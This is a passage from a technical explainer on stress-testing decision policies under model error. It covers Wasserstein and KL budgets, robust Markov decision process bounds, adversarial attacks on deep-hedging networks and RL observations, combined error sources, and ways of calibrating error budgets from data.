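A KL budget changes how likely each run is, whereas a Wasserstein budget can change what happens in it. Let x be the random input to a run, such as a sequence of gusts or share prices, and let f(x) be the resulting cost. The adversary may shift every input, but the root mean square of the shifts can be at most ε. For a small shift, the cost changes by roughly the gradient of f times the shift. The adversary therefore does best to push each input along its gradient, and to push harder where the gradient is steeper. The result is

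worst-case mean cost ≈ nominal mean + ε × √(average of ‖∇f(x)‖²)

*Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version. If the budget limits the average p-th power of the shifts, for any p above 1, the formula uses the q-th root of the average q-th power of the gradient norms, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose the cost rises by 1 per unit of gust speed in half the runs and by 3 in the other half. The root mean square of the gradients is √5 ≈ 2.24, so a budget of 0.1 raises the mean cost by about 0.224. The adversary does this by shifting the gust speed by 0.045 in the runs with gradient 1 and by 0.134 in the runs with gradient 3. If no run could shift by more than 0.1, the increase would be 0.2, which is the budget times the mean gradient.

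Knowing more about the inputs can lower the slope. Bartl and colleagues price a call option that pays the amount by which a share ends above 1.2, when the share starts at 1 and has a volatility of 20% a year. The gradient is 1 if the option pays out and 0 otherwise, and the probability of a payout is 15.6%. Without further constraints, the slope is the root mean square of the gradient, √0.156 = 0.395. But pricing theory fixes the average final share price, so the adversary can raise some outcomes only by lowering others. This reduces the slope to the standard deviation of the gradient, 0.363. A budget of 0.01 then adds 0.0036 to a price of 0.0215, or about 17%.

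Bartl and colleagues also find that re-optimising the decision once the budget is known does not change the slope. If a policy is the only optimal one in the nominal model, retraining it after a bad score can lower the worst-case cost only by an amount that becomes negligible relative to the budget as the budget shrinks. Robust training can still help at larger budgets, or when the original policy was not optimal, which is likely for a neural network.

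The tester needs gradients of the total cost with respect to the inputs. Ordinary backpropagation provides them in a market simulator where the policy's trades do not affect prices. They are harder to get for simulated robots, because a foot touching the ground slightly earlier can abruptly change the rest of the run. The gradient may then be enormous or may not exist.

### An approximation and a guarantee

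A slope is not a certificate, since the true loss may be larger than predicted, as it was for the machine's repairs. Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision* *Problems*, prove a bound that is also proportional to the budget but holds at every budget their assumptions allow. They put a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around each row of transition probabilities. Their bound needs two constants. L_r is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between states or actions, and L_P is the most that the transition row can change per unit, measured by the Wasserstein distance. If γ × L_P is below 1 and the nominal model is correct, then

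nominal value − worst-case value ≤ ε × L_r × (1 + γ) / [(1 − γ) × (1 − γ × L_P)]

If the true model can be anywhere in the ball, the bound doubles, because two models in the ball can be 2ε apart. The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound. When rewards are unbounded, the theorem also requires a lower discount factor.

Neufeld and Sester compare the best value achievable in a known model with the best achievable worst-case value, and these may come from different policies. To apply the theorem to one fixed policy, the tester can treat the policy as part of the environment, which leaves only one available action. The two constants must then account for how the policy responds to the state, and they can be very large if the policy changes its action abruptly.

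Suppose the machine's "working" and "broken" states are a distance of 1 apart. The rewards are 1 and −0.2, so L_r is 1.2. The transition rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) differ by 0.4 of probability mass, so L_P is 0.4. The bound on the loss in value is then 1.2 × 1.9/(0.1 × 0.64) = 35.6 times ε. At a budget of 0.1, this guarantees a value of at least 4.75, whereas the earlier certificate guaranteed only −2. The true worst case is 6.625.

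The bound is 2.1 times the true loss because it allows for rewards that depend on the next state, while the machine's depend only on the current state. Repeating the proof for that case replaces 1 + γ with γ and gives a bound of 16.875 times ε, which equals the true loss.

Neufeld and Sester illustrate the bound with a game in which a player tosses ten coins at each step. Before each toss, the player can bet 1 that the number of heads will be higher or lower than last time. The tosses are independent, so L_P is 0, and L_r is 1. With a discount factor of 0.45, the bound is 2.64 times ε. Allowing the distribution of heads to shift by 0.1 of a head on average can therefore lower the best value by at most 0.26.

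### Where the slope misleads

When a policy acts on a threshold, its performance can have a slope of zero at small error budgets and still drop sharply at a larger one. The policy that orders a repair when its sensor reads above 0.5, halfway between the readings for a working and a broken machine, loses nothing as long as errors stay below 0.5. Its value falls to −2 once errors can be slightly larger than 0.5.

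Under a Wasserstein budget, any positive budget does damage, but the slope at zero budget is zero because the loss is proportional to the square of the budget. If the shifts at each step can have a root mean square of 0.1, the attacker can leave 96% of readings alone and move the other 4% by 0.5, which lowers the machine's value by about 0.39. The theorem of Bartl and colleagues does not cover this case because it requires a differentiable cost. A neural network that always takes its highest-scoring action has many thresholds where that action changes, and its gradient does not reveal them.

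With a KL budget, the formula can underestimate the worst case when catastrophes are rare. Suppose 999 runs in 1,000 cost 1 and the remaining one costs 1,000. The mean cost is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 31.6, so for a radius of 0.02 the formula gives a worst-case mean cost of 8.3. The exact figure is 13.4. If the sample contains no catastrophe, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula gives no increase in cost.

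When the budget is measured in probability mass, a catastrophe can account for most of the slope. If the machine could be destroyed from either state and a destroyed machine were worth −100, the slope would rise from 16.9 to about 975. That figure would barely reflect how the policy handles ordinary breakdowns, so the tester should report it separately or exclude the catastrophe where it is physically impossible.

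A second calculation at a realistic budget reveals most of these problems. The tester can compare the slope's prediction with the result of an exact method or, if none is available, an attack. If the attack does much more damage than the slope predicts, the curve has bent downwards, and the tester should not use the slope at that budget. If the attack does little damage, the result is harder to interpret, because the attack may be weak.

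### Attacks on hedging policies

The derivation of the Wasserstein formula also gives the direction and size of each shift, which can be used to construct an attack. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, used this attack against neural networks that hedge options. They trained a network in the Heston model, a standard market model with random volatility, to hedge a call option by trading the share and a contract whose value depends on the share's variance. The network's loss is the CVaR of the final shortfall.

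The budget limits how far price paths can move. The distance between two paths is the largest difference between their prices on any one day, and the budget applies to an average of this distance over all the paths. A one-step attack computes how the loss on each path responds to each day's price. It then moves every price on that path except the starting price by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the loss, with larger moves for more sensitive paths.

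He and colleagues also refine this attack by repeating it in small steps and scaling the result back to the budget. Their strongest version updates the size and direction of each path's shift separately, over 20 steps. The table compares the losses it caused for one frozen hedge with a straight-line prediction from the loss at a budget of 0.01.

| Budget | Straight-line prediction | Attack on prices | Attack on prices and variance |
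|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.928 | 1.928 | 1.928 |
| 0.01 | 1.964 | 1.964 | 1.966 |
| 0.05 | 2.109 | 2.136 | 2.145 |
| 0.1 | 2.290 | 2.447 | 2.466 |
| 0.3 | 3.014 | 4.577 | 4.590 |
| 0.5 | 3.738 | 8.075 | 7.739 |

The straight line predicts the increase well up to a budget of about 0.05. At 0.5, it predicts less than a third of the increase the attack caused. This is probably because a hedged call loses money roughly in proportion to the square of the share's daily moves. Pushing prices alternately up and down makes those moves larger, so the extra cost grows faster than the size of the push.

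All of these figures are lower bounds on the worst-case loss, and the last row shows that at least one is too low. The search found a loss of 7.739 for the combined attack on prices and variance, but an attacker could cause a loss of at least 8.075 by changing only the prices.

The printed formula for scaling the attack back has another problem. It multiplies the shifts by the larger of 1 and the ratio of the budget to their current size, which would leave oversized shifts unchanged. It should use the smaller of the two. This is probably a misprint, but if the software has the same error, the attacks may have exceeded their stated budgets.

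Smaller attacks barely change the ordinary statistics of the price paths. He and colleagues found that budgets below 0.1 changed the paths' autocorrelations by less than 0.005, yet a budget of 0.05 raised the loss by 11%. A simulator can therefore match the usual summary statistics of market data and still give a misleading score.

Slopes can also help to compare policies. He and colleagues trained another hedge against attacks with a budget of 0.1. Its loss is 1.980 without an attack and 2.004 at a budget of 0.01, so its slope is about 2.4, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary hedge. These slopes predict that the second hedge becomes the better one at a budget of about 0.04. In the measured losses, the ranking changes between 0.03 and 0.05. (The comparison is rough, because the figures come from separate experiments.)

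### Adding a budget for probabilities

Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, let the attacker change the probabilities of the price paths as well as the paths themselves. They prove that for small budgets the two effects add:

worst-case loss ≈ nominal loss + ε × (gradient term) + √(2τ) × (standard deviation of the loss)

Here ε is the Wasserstein budget and τ is the KL radius. The gradient term measures how sensitive the loss is to changes within a path, and the standard deviation measures how much the loss varies between paths, so a hedge can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

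Schneider and colleagues' attack first increases the probability of each path in proportion to how far its loss is above average. This linear tilting is accurate for small radii, but it stops working once the path with the lowest loss reaches a probability of zero, because tilting further would make that probability negative. Part of a large budget therefore stays unused. In their experiments, they switch to exponential tilting, which keeps every probability positive.

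The five floors have average returns of 100, 98, 95, 80 and 40. With equal prior weights and a KL radius of 1, linear tilting stops when the first floor's weight reaches zero. By then it has used only 0.76 of the radius and lowered the mean return to 53.7. Exponential tilting uses the full radius and lowers the mean to 47.3. A tester who used linear tilting would therefore report a worst-case mean return 6.4 points too high.

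Schneider and colleagues used the attacks to train hedges and did not report how the loss of one fixed hedge rises with the budget. Their main experiment simulates a market that changes over eight periods, with 4,000 paths in each. The long-run variance of the share rises from 0.04 to 0.16, and its expected annual return from 0 to 20%. They trained on the first five periods, chose the budgets on the sixth, and tested the frozen hedges on the last two. The results for the final period, averaged over five training runs, were:

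| Attack used in training | Wasserstein budget | KL radius | CVaR of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.99 |
| Probabilities only | – | 1.0 | 8.13 |
| Paths only | 0.2 | – | 7.81 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7.27 |

Training against both kinds of error lowered the loss by 19%, which suggests that the formula's two terms describe weaknesses that a real market change can expose. When Schneider and colleagues also gave more weight to recent training data, the loss fell slightly further, to 7.22. In an unchanging market, the selected KL radius was zero, and attacks on the paths alone lowered the loss by only 2.4%.

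The evidence from models fitted to real share prices is weaker. Schneider and colleagues fitted separate models to three historical periods for five companies and trained hedges in two ways for each company. Training with the combined attack lowered the test risk in six of the ten comparisons with ordinary training and raised it in one. In the other three, ordinary training did better on the validation data, so the procedure selected no attack.

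The KL radii that worked best for training in the changing market are far too large for the first-order formula to give a reliable score. At a radius of 0.6, the attack on 4,000 paths left an effective sample size of 691. In the two-outcome example, the formula misses about a quarter of the cost increase at a radius of 0.5.

A one-step attack may also be strong enough for training but too weak for testing. In the unchanging market, hedges trained with one-step attacks had a test loss of 3.543, and those trained with multi-step attacks had 3.545. Schneider and colleagues reasonably conclude that the one-step attack, which needs less computation, is sufficient for training there. Testing a finished hedge requires finding the most harmful paths within the budget, and even multi-step attacks can miss them. At large budgets, the two multi-step attacks of He and colleagues reached losses of 7.54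 and 8.07 on the same hedge.

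## Several errors at once, and budgets spread over time

A machine with an unreliable sensor may also fail more often than its records suggest, and its repairs may cost more than assumed. A tester can evaluate each error alone, but the sum of the three losses does not equal the loss when all three errors occur together.

### Errors with separate budgets

Suppose the failure probability may be up to 0.05 higher than assumed, an attacker can replace the sensor reading with probability 0.1 at each step, and a repair step may cost 0.3 instead of 0.2. Each error has its own budget, so using one leaves the others untouched. With all three at their most harmful, the machine's values satisfy

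V(working) = 0.9 × [1 + 0.9 × (0.85 × V(working) + 0.15 × V(broken))] + 0.1 × [−0.3 + 0.9 × V(working)]

V(broken) = 0.9 × [−0.3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(working) + 0.5 × V(broken))] + 0.1 × [0.9 × V(broken)]

A working machine is then worth 6.489, which is 1.823 less than its nominal value of 8.3125. Separately, the errors cause losses of 0.677 (dynamics), 0.978 (observations) and 0.141 (costs), which sum to only 1.796.

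The sum is too low because the other two errors increase the number of repair steps, and the price error applies to each one. In the nominal model, the policy makes 1.41 discounted repair steps. More frequent failures raise this to 1.97, false readings to 2.11, and both together to 2.55. An extra 0.1 per repair step therefore adds 0.255 to the discounted cost instead of 0.141.

The errors in the dynamics and the observations partly offset each other. Together they cause a loss of 1.568, although their separate losses sum to 1.655. A false alarm stops production for a step, and an idle machine cannot fail. With false alarms, the policy runs a working machine for 7.76 discounted steps instead of 8.59, so a higher failure probability applies to fewer steps. In this example, the two effects nearly cancel, and the sum of the separate losses is only 1.5% too low.

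The gap can be much larger when a policy has a safety margin. Suppose a car normally stops 10 metres before a barrier. Worn brakes add 6 metres to its stopping distance, and a faulty distance sensor makes it start braking 6 metres too late. With either error alone, the car still stops 4 metres before the barrier, so separate tests show no crash, but with both, it hits the barrier. If each error added 12 metres, either one alone would cause the crash, and adding the two losses would count it twice.

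If the policy has no memory and each source of error has a rectangular set, one recursion handles all three errors. In each state, the tester finds the worst row of transition probabilities for every action and subtracts the largest allowed cost error. The tester then picks the false reading that leads the policy to the worst of these actions. For a neural policy, a trained attacker can output all the errors at once, with a separate limit on each.

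### Errors that share one budget

When several costs depend on the same uncertain model, their separate worst cases sum to at least the worst case of the total. Let C₁ and C₂ be two costs of a run, and let Q* be the allowed distribution of runs that makes their expected total highest. Then

max over Q of E_Q[C₁ + C₂] = E_Q*[C₁] + E_Q*[C₂] ≤ max over Q of E_Q[C₁] + max over Q of E_Q[C₂]

The inequality holds because each separate maximum is taken over a set of distributions that includes Q*. The two sides are equal only if a single distribution is worst for both costs.

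Suppose the trading cost is 10 in 10% of runs and 1 in the rest. The funding cost has the same distribution but is high in different runs. With a KL radius of 0.02, each cost has a worst-case mean of 2.48, so the two add up to almost 5. The worst-case mean of their total is only 4.55, because a single KL budget is split between two groups of expensive runs. If both costs were high in the same runs, the worst-case mean of the total would also be almost 5.

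This is why Sakuma stresses the total of his three hedging costs instead of adding three separately stressed reserves. He splits the reserve by averaging each cost under the weights for the total. In the example above, each of the two costs averages 2.28 under those weights, and the two shares add up to the total.

This split shows which costs the bank pays in the worst case, but not which modelling error caused them. If liquidity is worse than assumed, all of the extra expense may appear under trading costs. The proof also requires the total to be a sum of costs, so it does not cover a shared limit on different kinds of error whose effects do not simply add up, such as a car's worn brakes and a wrong distance reading.

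### Dividing a joint loss among its sources

When each source has its own budget, a tester can add the sources one at a time and record how much the loss grows. These increases add up to the joint loss, but their sizes depend on the order. The machine's price error accounts for 0.141 if the tester adds it first and 0.255 if the tester adds it last. In the car example, this method attributes the whole crash to whichever error the tester adds second.

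Removing one source of error from the full set gives the same figure as adding it last, and this is what the owner would gain by eliminating that error alone. For the machine, a perfect sensor would recover 0.949, and knowing the exact failure probability would recover 0.635. These removal figures do not add up to the joint loss either, because each is calculated with the other errors still present.

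A fairer division averages each source's contribution over all possible orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

| Source | Loss on its own | Loss when added last | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 0.677 | 0.635 | 0.658 |
| Observations | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.965 |
| Costs | 0.141 | 0.255 | 0.200 |
| Sum | 1.796 | 1.839 | 1.823 |

The average splits the blame for the car crash equally between the two faults. That is reasonable for explaining the causes but a poor guide to repairs, since fixing either fault would prevent the crash. An owner deciding what to fix should use the removal figures and check combinations of repairs.

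Three sources of error have eight combinations, including the one with no errors, and five have 32. Each combination needs its own worst-case calculation, because the most harmful false reading may change when the dynamics are also wrong. If the scores come from attacks, each is only an upper bound on the worst-case score, so the difference between two of them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. Adding a source cannot reduce the worst-case loss, because the attacker may leave it unused. If the measured loss falls when a source is added, the search with more sources was too weak.

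### The same sensor under different limits over time

A limit on the error at each step does not restrict how errors at different steps are related. In the earlier example, the sensor reads 0 for a working machine and 1 for a broken one, and the repair threshold is 0.5. Here we assume that the sensor's error never exceeds 0.6. The table adds further limits and gives the resulting worst-case value of a working machine.

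| Further limit on the error | Typical cause | What the calculation must track | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Interference of any pattern | Nothing extra | −2 |
| Same error throughout the run | Miscalibrated sensor | Nothing extra, but a separate test for each offset | −2 |
| Starts at 0, changes by at most 0.12 per step | Drifting sensor | Current error | 2.41 |
| Sizes add up to at most 1.2 over the run | Jammer with a limited battery | Unused part of the total | 6.35 |
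| At most one wrong reading | Isolated fault | Number of faults left | 7.28 |

All of these rows respect the limit of 0.6 per step, so the first row's certificate also holds for the others. A tester can start with that row, which needs only the ordinary recursion. If the policy meets its requirement there, the other calculations are unnecessary. In this example, the certificate of −2 is useless to an owner who expects only isolated faults, and tracking the number of faults raises it to 7.28.

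### Limits on the total error

To apply a limit on the total, the tester adds the unused budget to the state, so that the attacker's choice depends on both the machine's condition and the remaining budget. The unused budget is continuous, so the tester has to divide it into levels, and 100 levels multiply the number of states by 100. The sensor example doesn't need these levels, because each false reading requires an error of more than 0.5, and a total of 1.2 therefore allows two false readings but not three.

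*Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains that two measures from risk management are among the ways to limit the total error in the dynamics. One of them, CVaR over the worst 20% of runs, lets the attacker make any run at most 5 times as likely as it is under the nominal model. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the changes at each step multiply together and count toward the same cap. For example, if the attacker doubles a machine's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2 at one step and the machine fails, the attacker can make the rest of the run at most 2.5 times as likely. If the machine keeps working, that limit is about 5.6, because the attacker's change made this outcome slightly less likely than under the nominal model.

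The other measure, entropic value-at-risk, is the worst case under a single KL radius shared by all the steps of a run. A level of 20% corresponds to a radius of 1.61. For both measures, the most harmful transition probabilities can depend on the run's entire history so far. The uncertainty set is not rectangular, but the tester can still compute a fixed policy's worst case by reweighting its complete runs.

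### Counting the steps that go wrong

Some errors are rare but can be large. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, limit how many times a system may depart from its nominal model, without requiring those departures to be small. Their examples include a storm on a helicopter's route and a market crash.

For a fixed policy, let U_d(s) be the worst-case value in state s when d deviations remain. It is the lower of two numbers:

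- the value of a nominal step, followed by U_d at the next state
- the value of the most harmful allowed step, followed by U_(d−1) at the next state

When d is zero, only the nominal step is possible. The calculation therefore needs d + 1 copies of each state, so allowing three faults makes the problem four times as large.

If the machine starts in working order and the attacker can falsify one reading, the attacker does best to cause a false alarm at once, which gives a value of −0.2 + 0.9 × 8.3125 = 7.28. A second false alarm at the next step lowers the value to −0.2 + 0.9 × 7.28 = 6.35. If the machine starts broken, an attacker with one false reading does best to wait until the repair succeeds and then cause a false alarm. This gives a value of 5.59, compared with 5.79 if the attacker hides the fault immediately. Random fault injection would usually miss this timing.

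Mannor and colleagues also study a version in which at most D states, rather than D steps, have wrong parameters, and the adversary must choose those states before the run. If an action can lead to one of two states and only one deviation is allowed, an adversary who can react waits to see which state the system reaches and then disturbs it, while one in the fixed version has to pick a state beforehand.

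Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in the fixed version is NP-hard, even if the possible parameters in each state form a single line segment. If only the rewards are uncertain, finding it takes polynomial time under mild conditions. Evaluating one given policy is manageable when D is small, because the tester can run the ordinary recursion for every choice of states. With three states chosen out of 20, this takes 1,140 recursions, but with three out of 1,000 it takes about 166 million.

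The version with a reacting attacker is easier to compute, but it assumes that the decision-maker sees each deviation after it happens. According to Grand-Clément's notes, this assumption is questionable because someone who observes only the sequence of states usually cannot tell an unlucky transition from a changed probability. The objection matters when designing a policy that keeps count of deviations, but not when evaluating a finished policy that ignores the count, since only the simulated attacker then needs to know it.

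The model also relies on deviations being rare. If they occur independently with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps, a bound proved by Mannor and colleagues implies with 95% confidence that at most four will occur. (An exact calculation gives three.) A loose connector that causes a burst of ten wrong readings breaks the assumption of independence. The tester could count the burst as one fault that lasts ten steps, but the state would then have to include how many steps of the current fault remain.

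### k-rectangular sets

A k-rectangular set generalises the fault counter. Once the attacker has fixed the transition probabilities in some states, the possibilities in the other states may depend on those choices. The set is k-rectangular if, for every group of remaining states, the earlier choices can lead to at most k different sets of possibilities. An ordinary rectangular set has k = 1. A limit of three deviations has k = 4, because zero, one, two or three deviations may be left.

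The tester labels each state with the remaining possibilities, which multiplies the number of states by at most k. The labels make the problem rectangular on this larger set of states, so this is consistent with the theorem of Grand-Clément and colleagues about rectangular sets and the recursion.

The number k can be very large. If the uncertainty set consists of ten candidate models, the transitions fixed so far may be compatible with any of up to 1,023 combinations of models, each needing its own label. The definition also assumes a finite run in which the system visits each state at most once, so it does not directly cover the machine, which returns to the same two states indefinitely.

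### Errors that change slowly

In the drifting-sensor row, the error takes five steps to grow from 0 to 0.6, so the policy's first five decisions are correct. The attacker then holds the error at 0.6, and the machine always looks broken whether or not it works, so the policy pays for repairs forever. In this case, limiting the error's rate of change only delays the damage. Recalibrating the sensor every five steps would prevent the damage completely, but a test that limits only the size of the error at each step would not reveal this.

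Limiting how fast an error can change reduces the damage much more when the attacker has to keep reversing the error. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, a system with two states earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. An uncertain parameter sets the probability that the next state is the first one, regardless of the current state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a constant parameter, the value starting from the first state is at least 4.99. If the parameter can jump between 0 and 1 at every step, the attacker can always send the system to the other state, and the value falls to 0. A tester who models a constant parameter as free to change at every step would predict a value of 0 for a system whose actual value is at least about half of the maximum.

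That set is not rectangular, because the same parameter governs both states. If nature must also choose the parameter before seeing the current state, the calculation has to track a probability distribution over states instead of a single state. The same difficulty arises in decision problems with noisy sensors, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows.

To limit exactly how fast the error can change, the tester adds the current error to the state, which adds 17 numbers if the reading has 17. A trained attacker needs only a small modification. The tester gives it the previous error as an extra input and clips the new error to stay within both the size limit and the allowed change.

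### An experiment with time-coupled attacks

In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind in constrained reinforcement learning, where a policy must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. In their four simulated tasks, a ball or a car either circles a hazard zone or runs between two boundaries. They compared four training methods under several attacks on the observations and averaged the results over 50 episodes and ten random seeds.

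The "worst-case" attacker is limited in both the size of each perturbation and its change from the previous step. At every step, the limit on the change grows by a fraction α of the size of the previous perturbation, so it never shrinks. Suppose the maximum size is 0.1, α is 0.5, and the limit on the change starts at 0.01. If the attacker increases the perturbation as fast as possible, then after about seven steps it can switch from one extreme to the other in a single step, and the limit on the change no longer has any effect. The attack therefore resembles a drifting sensor only at the start of a run.

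The next table gives the average safety cost of two of the defences. One trains the policy against a "max-cost" attacker, which tries to raise the safety cost and can change its perturbations arbitrarily fast. The other is TCRL, Xu and colleagues' proposed defence against time-coupled attacks.

| Task | Trained against max-cost: max-cost attack | Trained against max-cost: time-coupled attack | TCRL: max-cost attack | TCRL: time-coupled attack |
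|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 8.58 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 3.84 |
| Ball, run | 4.58 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 1.56 |
| Car, circle | 2.74 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.38 |
| Car, run | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that TCRL has the lowest cost under the time-coupled attack in every task. But TCRL's cost is three to four times as high under the max-cost attack. Across the four training methods and four tasks, the max-cost attack caused a higher cost than the time-coupled attack in 11 of 16 cases. If we judge each policy by its highest cost under any of the attacks, TCRL is the best of the four methods in the two ball tasks, but training against the max-cost attacker is better than TCRL in the two car tasks.

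All the attackers had the same limit on the size of each perturbation. The time-coupled attacker had an additional restriction, so in principle it could not raise the safety cost more than the best attacker without that restriction. In the five cases where it did more damage than the max-cost attack, the max-cost search had missed a stronger available attack. The largest gap was for an undefended policy in the ball-run task, where the safety cost was 10.59 under the max-cost attack and 241.54 under the time-coupled one.

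The time-coupled search was also weak in places. In the car-run task, it raised the undefended policy's safety cost to 30.78, while random noise raised it to 54.52. The search is meant to minimise reward minus a fraction of the safety cost. Against TCRL, however, the reward rose in all four tasks, for example from 760 to 900 in the car-run task, while the safety cost rose by less than 4. The attack therefore did worse on its own objective than leaving the readings unchanged would have. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher rewards to TCRL's defensive strategy, but these results are poor evidence of TCRL's worst case because the attack helped the policy.

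TCRL also trains a network to estimate the worst-case safety cost, much as WocaR-RL does for the return. The estimate ignores the limit on how fast the errors can change, so an exact solution would be a valid but possibly pessimistic bound for slowly changing errors. The training target printed in the paper uses the lowest future cost over the actions an attacker could cause, although the definition requires the highest. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, the network underestimates the worst-case cost.

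These results do not show how much a limit on the rate of change reduces the harm, because the attackers differ in their aims as well as their limits. To measure this reduction, a tester would train the same attacker on one frozen policy under several such limits, using the same objective and the same number of settings each time. The damage should never decrease as the limit loosens, so any decrease would mean that the search for a damaging attack had failed.

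## How large the budget should be

The worst-case value of a policy can lie anywhere between its nominal value and some floor, depending on the budget. A budget that is too small leaves out errors that will occur and makes the score too good, while one that is too large gives nearly every policy the same poor score. The table shows how the value of a working machine changes when only the failure probability varies, for the original repair crew and for the faster one, which charges 0.5 per step and succeeds with probability 0.9.

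| Failure probability | Original crew | Faster crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nominal) | 8.31 | 8.65 |
| 0.2 | 7.04 | 7.52 |
| 0.5 | 4.60 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 2.55 | 2.54 |

With the original crew, the value is at least about 2.55 however often the machine fails, because the machine still earns 1 in each working step and half of all repair steps succeed. The faster crew gives the higher value at any failure probability below 0.99, but a tester who allowed every failure probability would conclude that the two crews are about equally good. To choose a more useful budget, the tester needs evidence about how large the errors really are.

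### Confidence and credible regions

If the nominal model comes from records, statistics can give the likely size of its errors. Suppose the owner recorded 100 steps with a working machine, ten of which ended in failure. The estimated failure probability is 0.1, and the exact binomial upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.164. If the repair probability is known, the worst-case value within that limit is 7.46. With 1,000 steps and 100 failures, the limit would fall to 0.117 and the worst-case value would rise to 8.07.

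The statistical method also affects the answer. Hoeffding's inequality is general and easy to apply, but for the 100 steps it gives a limit of 0.222 and a worst-case value of 6.80. If the owner requires a value of at least 7, the policy passes with the exact limit and fails with Hoeffding's.

Large models need wider margins because all the limits must hold at once. The simplest approach is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among the rows of transition probabilities. With 1,000 rows and normally distributed errors, each margin is about 2.4 times as wide as for a single row.

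Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) prove in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that if the uncertainty set contains the true model with probability 95%, the robust policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its true value with the same probability. This guarantee holds for every policy at once, including one trained on the data used to build the set. An ordinary confidence interval for a policy's average return needs fresh data, because training favours policies that happen to do well on the old data.

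Without any margin, the nominal score can be a poor guide. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, gives an example in which a policy is optimal for the estimated model, but above a certain confidence level its estimated cost is not a valid upper bound on its true cost at any sample size.

Confidence regions account for sampling error but not for changes in the system. Ramani bounds the loss when a policy runs in a system that differs from the one that produced the data. One part of the bound typically shrinks as the sample grows, and the other depends on the mismatch between the two systems. If all the records come from new machines, collecting more such records will not show how often worn machines fail.

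A Bayesian tester starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it with the records. With a uniform prior on the failure probability, ten failures in 100 steps give a 95% credible limit of 0.162, close to the confidence limit. The prior matters much more when data are sparse. Suppose a row has 1,000 possible next states, and the prior counts each as if it had occurred once. After 100 real observations, the updated model still gives at least 82% of the probability to states that never occurred. For such cases, Behzadian and colleagues recommend hierarchical priors, which let the model generalise from some states to others.

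### Why the set need not contain the true model

An uncertainty set that contains the true model is sufficient for a guarantee, but not always necessary. In the example with 100 recorded steps, the tester could replace the whole range of failure probabilities with the single value 0.164. This one-model set almost certainly does not contain the true model. The policy's value under this model, 7.46, is still a valid lower bound at 95% confidence, because any lower failure probability gives a higher value.

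To apply the percentile criterion to a fixed policy, the tester draws many models from the Bayesian posterior, computes the policy's value in each, and reports the value that the policy reaches or exceeds in 95% of them. Testing a finished policy requires only these repeated evaluations. Finding the policy with the best such percentile is NP-hard, so Behzadian and colleagues approximate it with uncertainty sets.

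When many quantities are uncertain, the worst case over a set that contains their true values with 95% probability can be far below the 5th percentile of the return. Suppose a policy's return depends linearly on 100 quantities with independent, normally distributed errors. The 5th percentile of the return is 1.64 standard deviations below its mean. An ellipsoid that contains the true values with 95% probability has a radius of about 11 standard deviations, so its worst case is nearly seven times as far below the mean.

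Behzadian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single transition that has three possible outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the outcome probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, which gives the bad outcome an average probability of about 0.048. They build two sets of roughly equal volume, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true outcome probabilities. They report a guaranteed return of −0.06 for one set and 0.16 for the other, which is narrower in the direction that affects the return.

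The percentile can be computed exactly here. There is an 80% chance that the bad outcome's probability is below 0.077, which makes the return at least 0.153. No set that contains the true row 80% of the time can guarantee a higher return, so the published 0.16 is slightly too high. The error could come from building the set from a finite number of posterior draws.

The percentile applies only when one unknown model stays the same throughout the run. It does not cover an attacker, or an error that changes in response to the policy's actions. For those, the tester still needs a set of possible errors and a worst-case calculation over that set.

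### Measured errors and engineering tolerances

A tester with an instrument more accurate than the sensor can measure the sensor's error on each reading and set the budget at a high percentile of those errors. The measurements should be held out, meaning that nobody used them to build the model or train the policy. Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026) work out the percentile in *Which Directions Matter?* for a class of optimisation problems in which errors have linear effects. They do not study policies, but the same statistics apply to a sensor's errors.

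If new errors should exceed the budget at most 5% of the time, setting it at the 95th percentile of the measured errors would make it too small about half the time. The formula therefore adds a correction for sampling error. With 1,000 measurements, 95% confidence and one measure of error size chosen in advance, the correction raises the percentile from 95 to 99.3. With fewer than 738 measurements, the formula gives no budget. If the tester also uses the data to choose up to five of 100 possible directions of error, the minimum rises to about 4,400 measurements.

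Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues offer split-conformal calibration as an alternative that works with fewer measurements. With 200 measured errors, the tester uses the 191st smallest as the budget. The next error then has at least a 95% chance of being within it. This probability is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, so errors may exceed the budget from one particular sample more often, for example 7% of the time.

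If the error has a 5% chance of exceeding the budget at each step, the budget is too small for a long run. With independent errors, a run of 100 steps has only a 0.6% chance of staying within the budget throughout. The tester should therefore record the largest error in each of 200 complete runs and set the budget to the 191st smallest of these. A new run under the same conditions will then stay within the budget with probability at least 95%. The calibration may not apply to a different policy, which could visit places where the sensor performs worse, such as a dark corridor.

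This method works better for errors in readings, positions and prices than for errors in probabilities. A single failure of the machine is not enough to tell whether the true failure probability was 0.1 or 0.2, so there is no individual error to measure.

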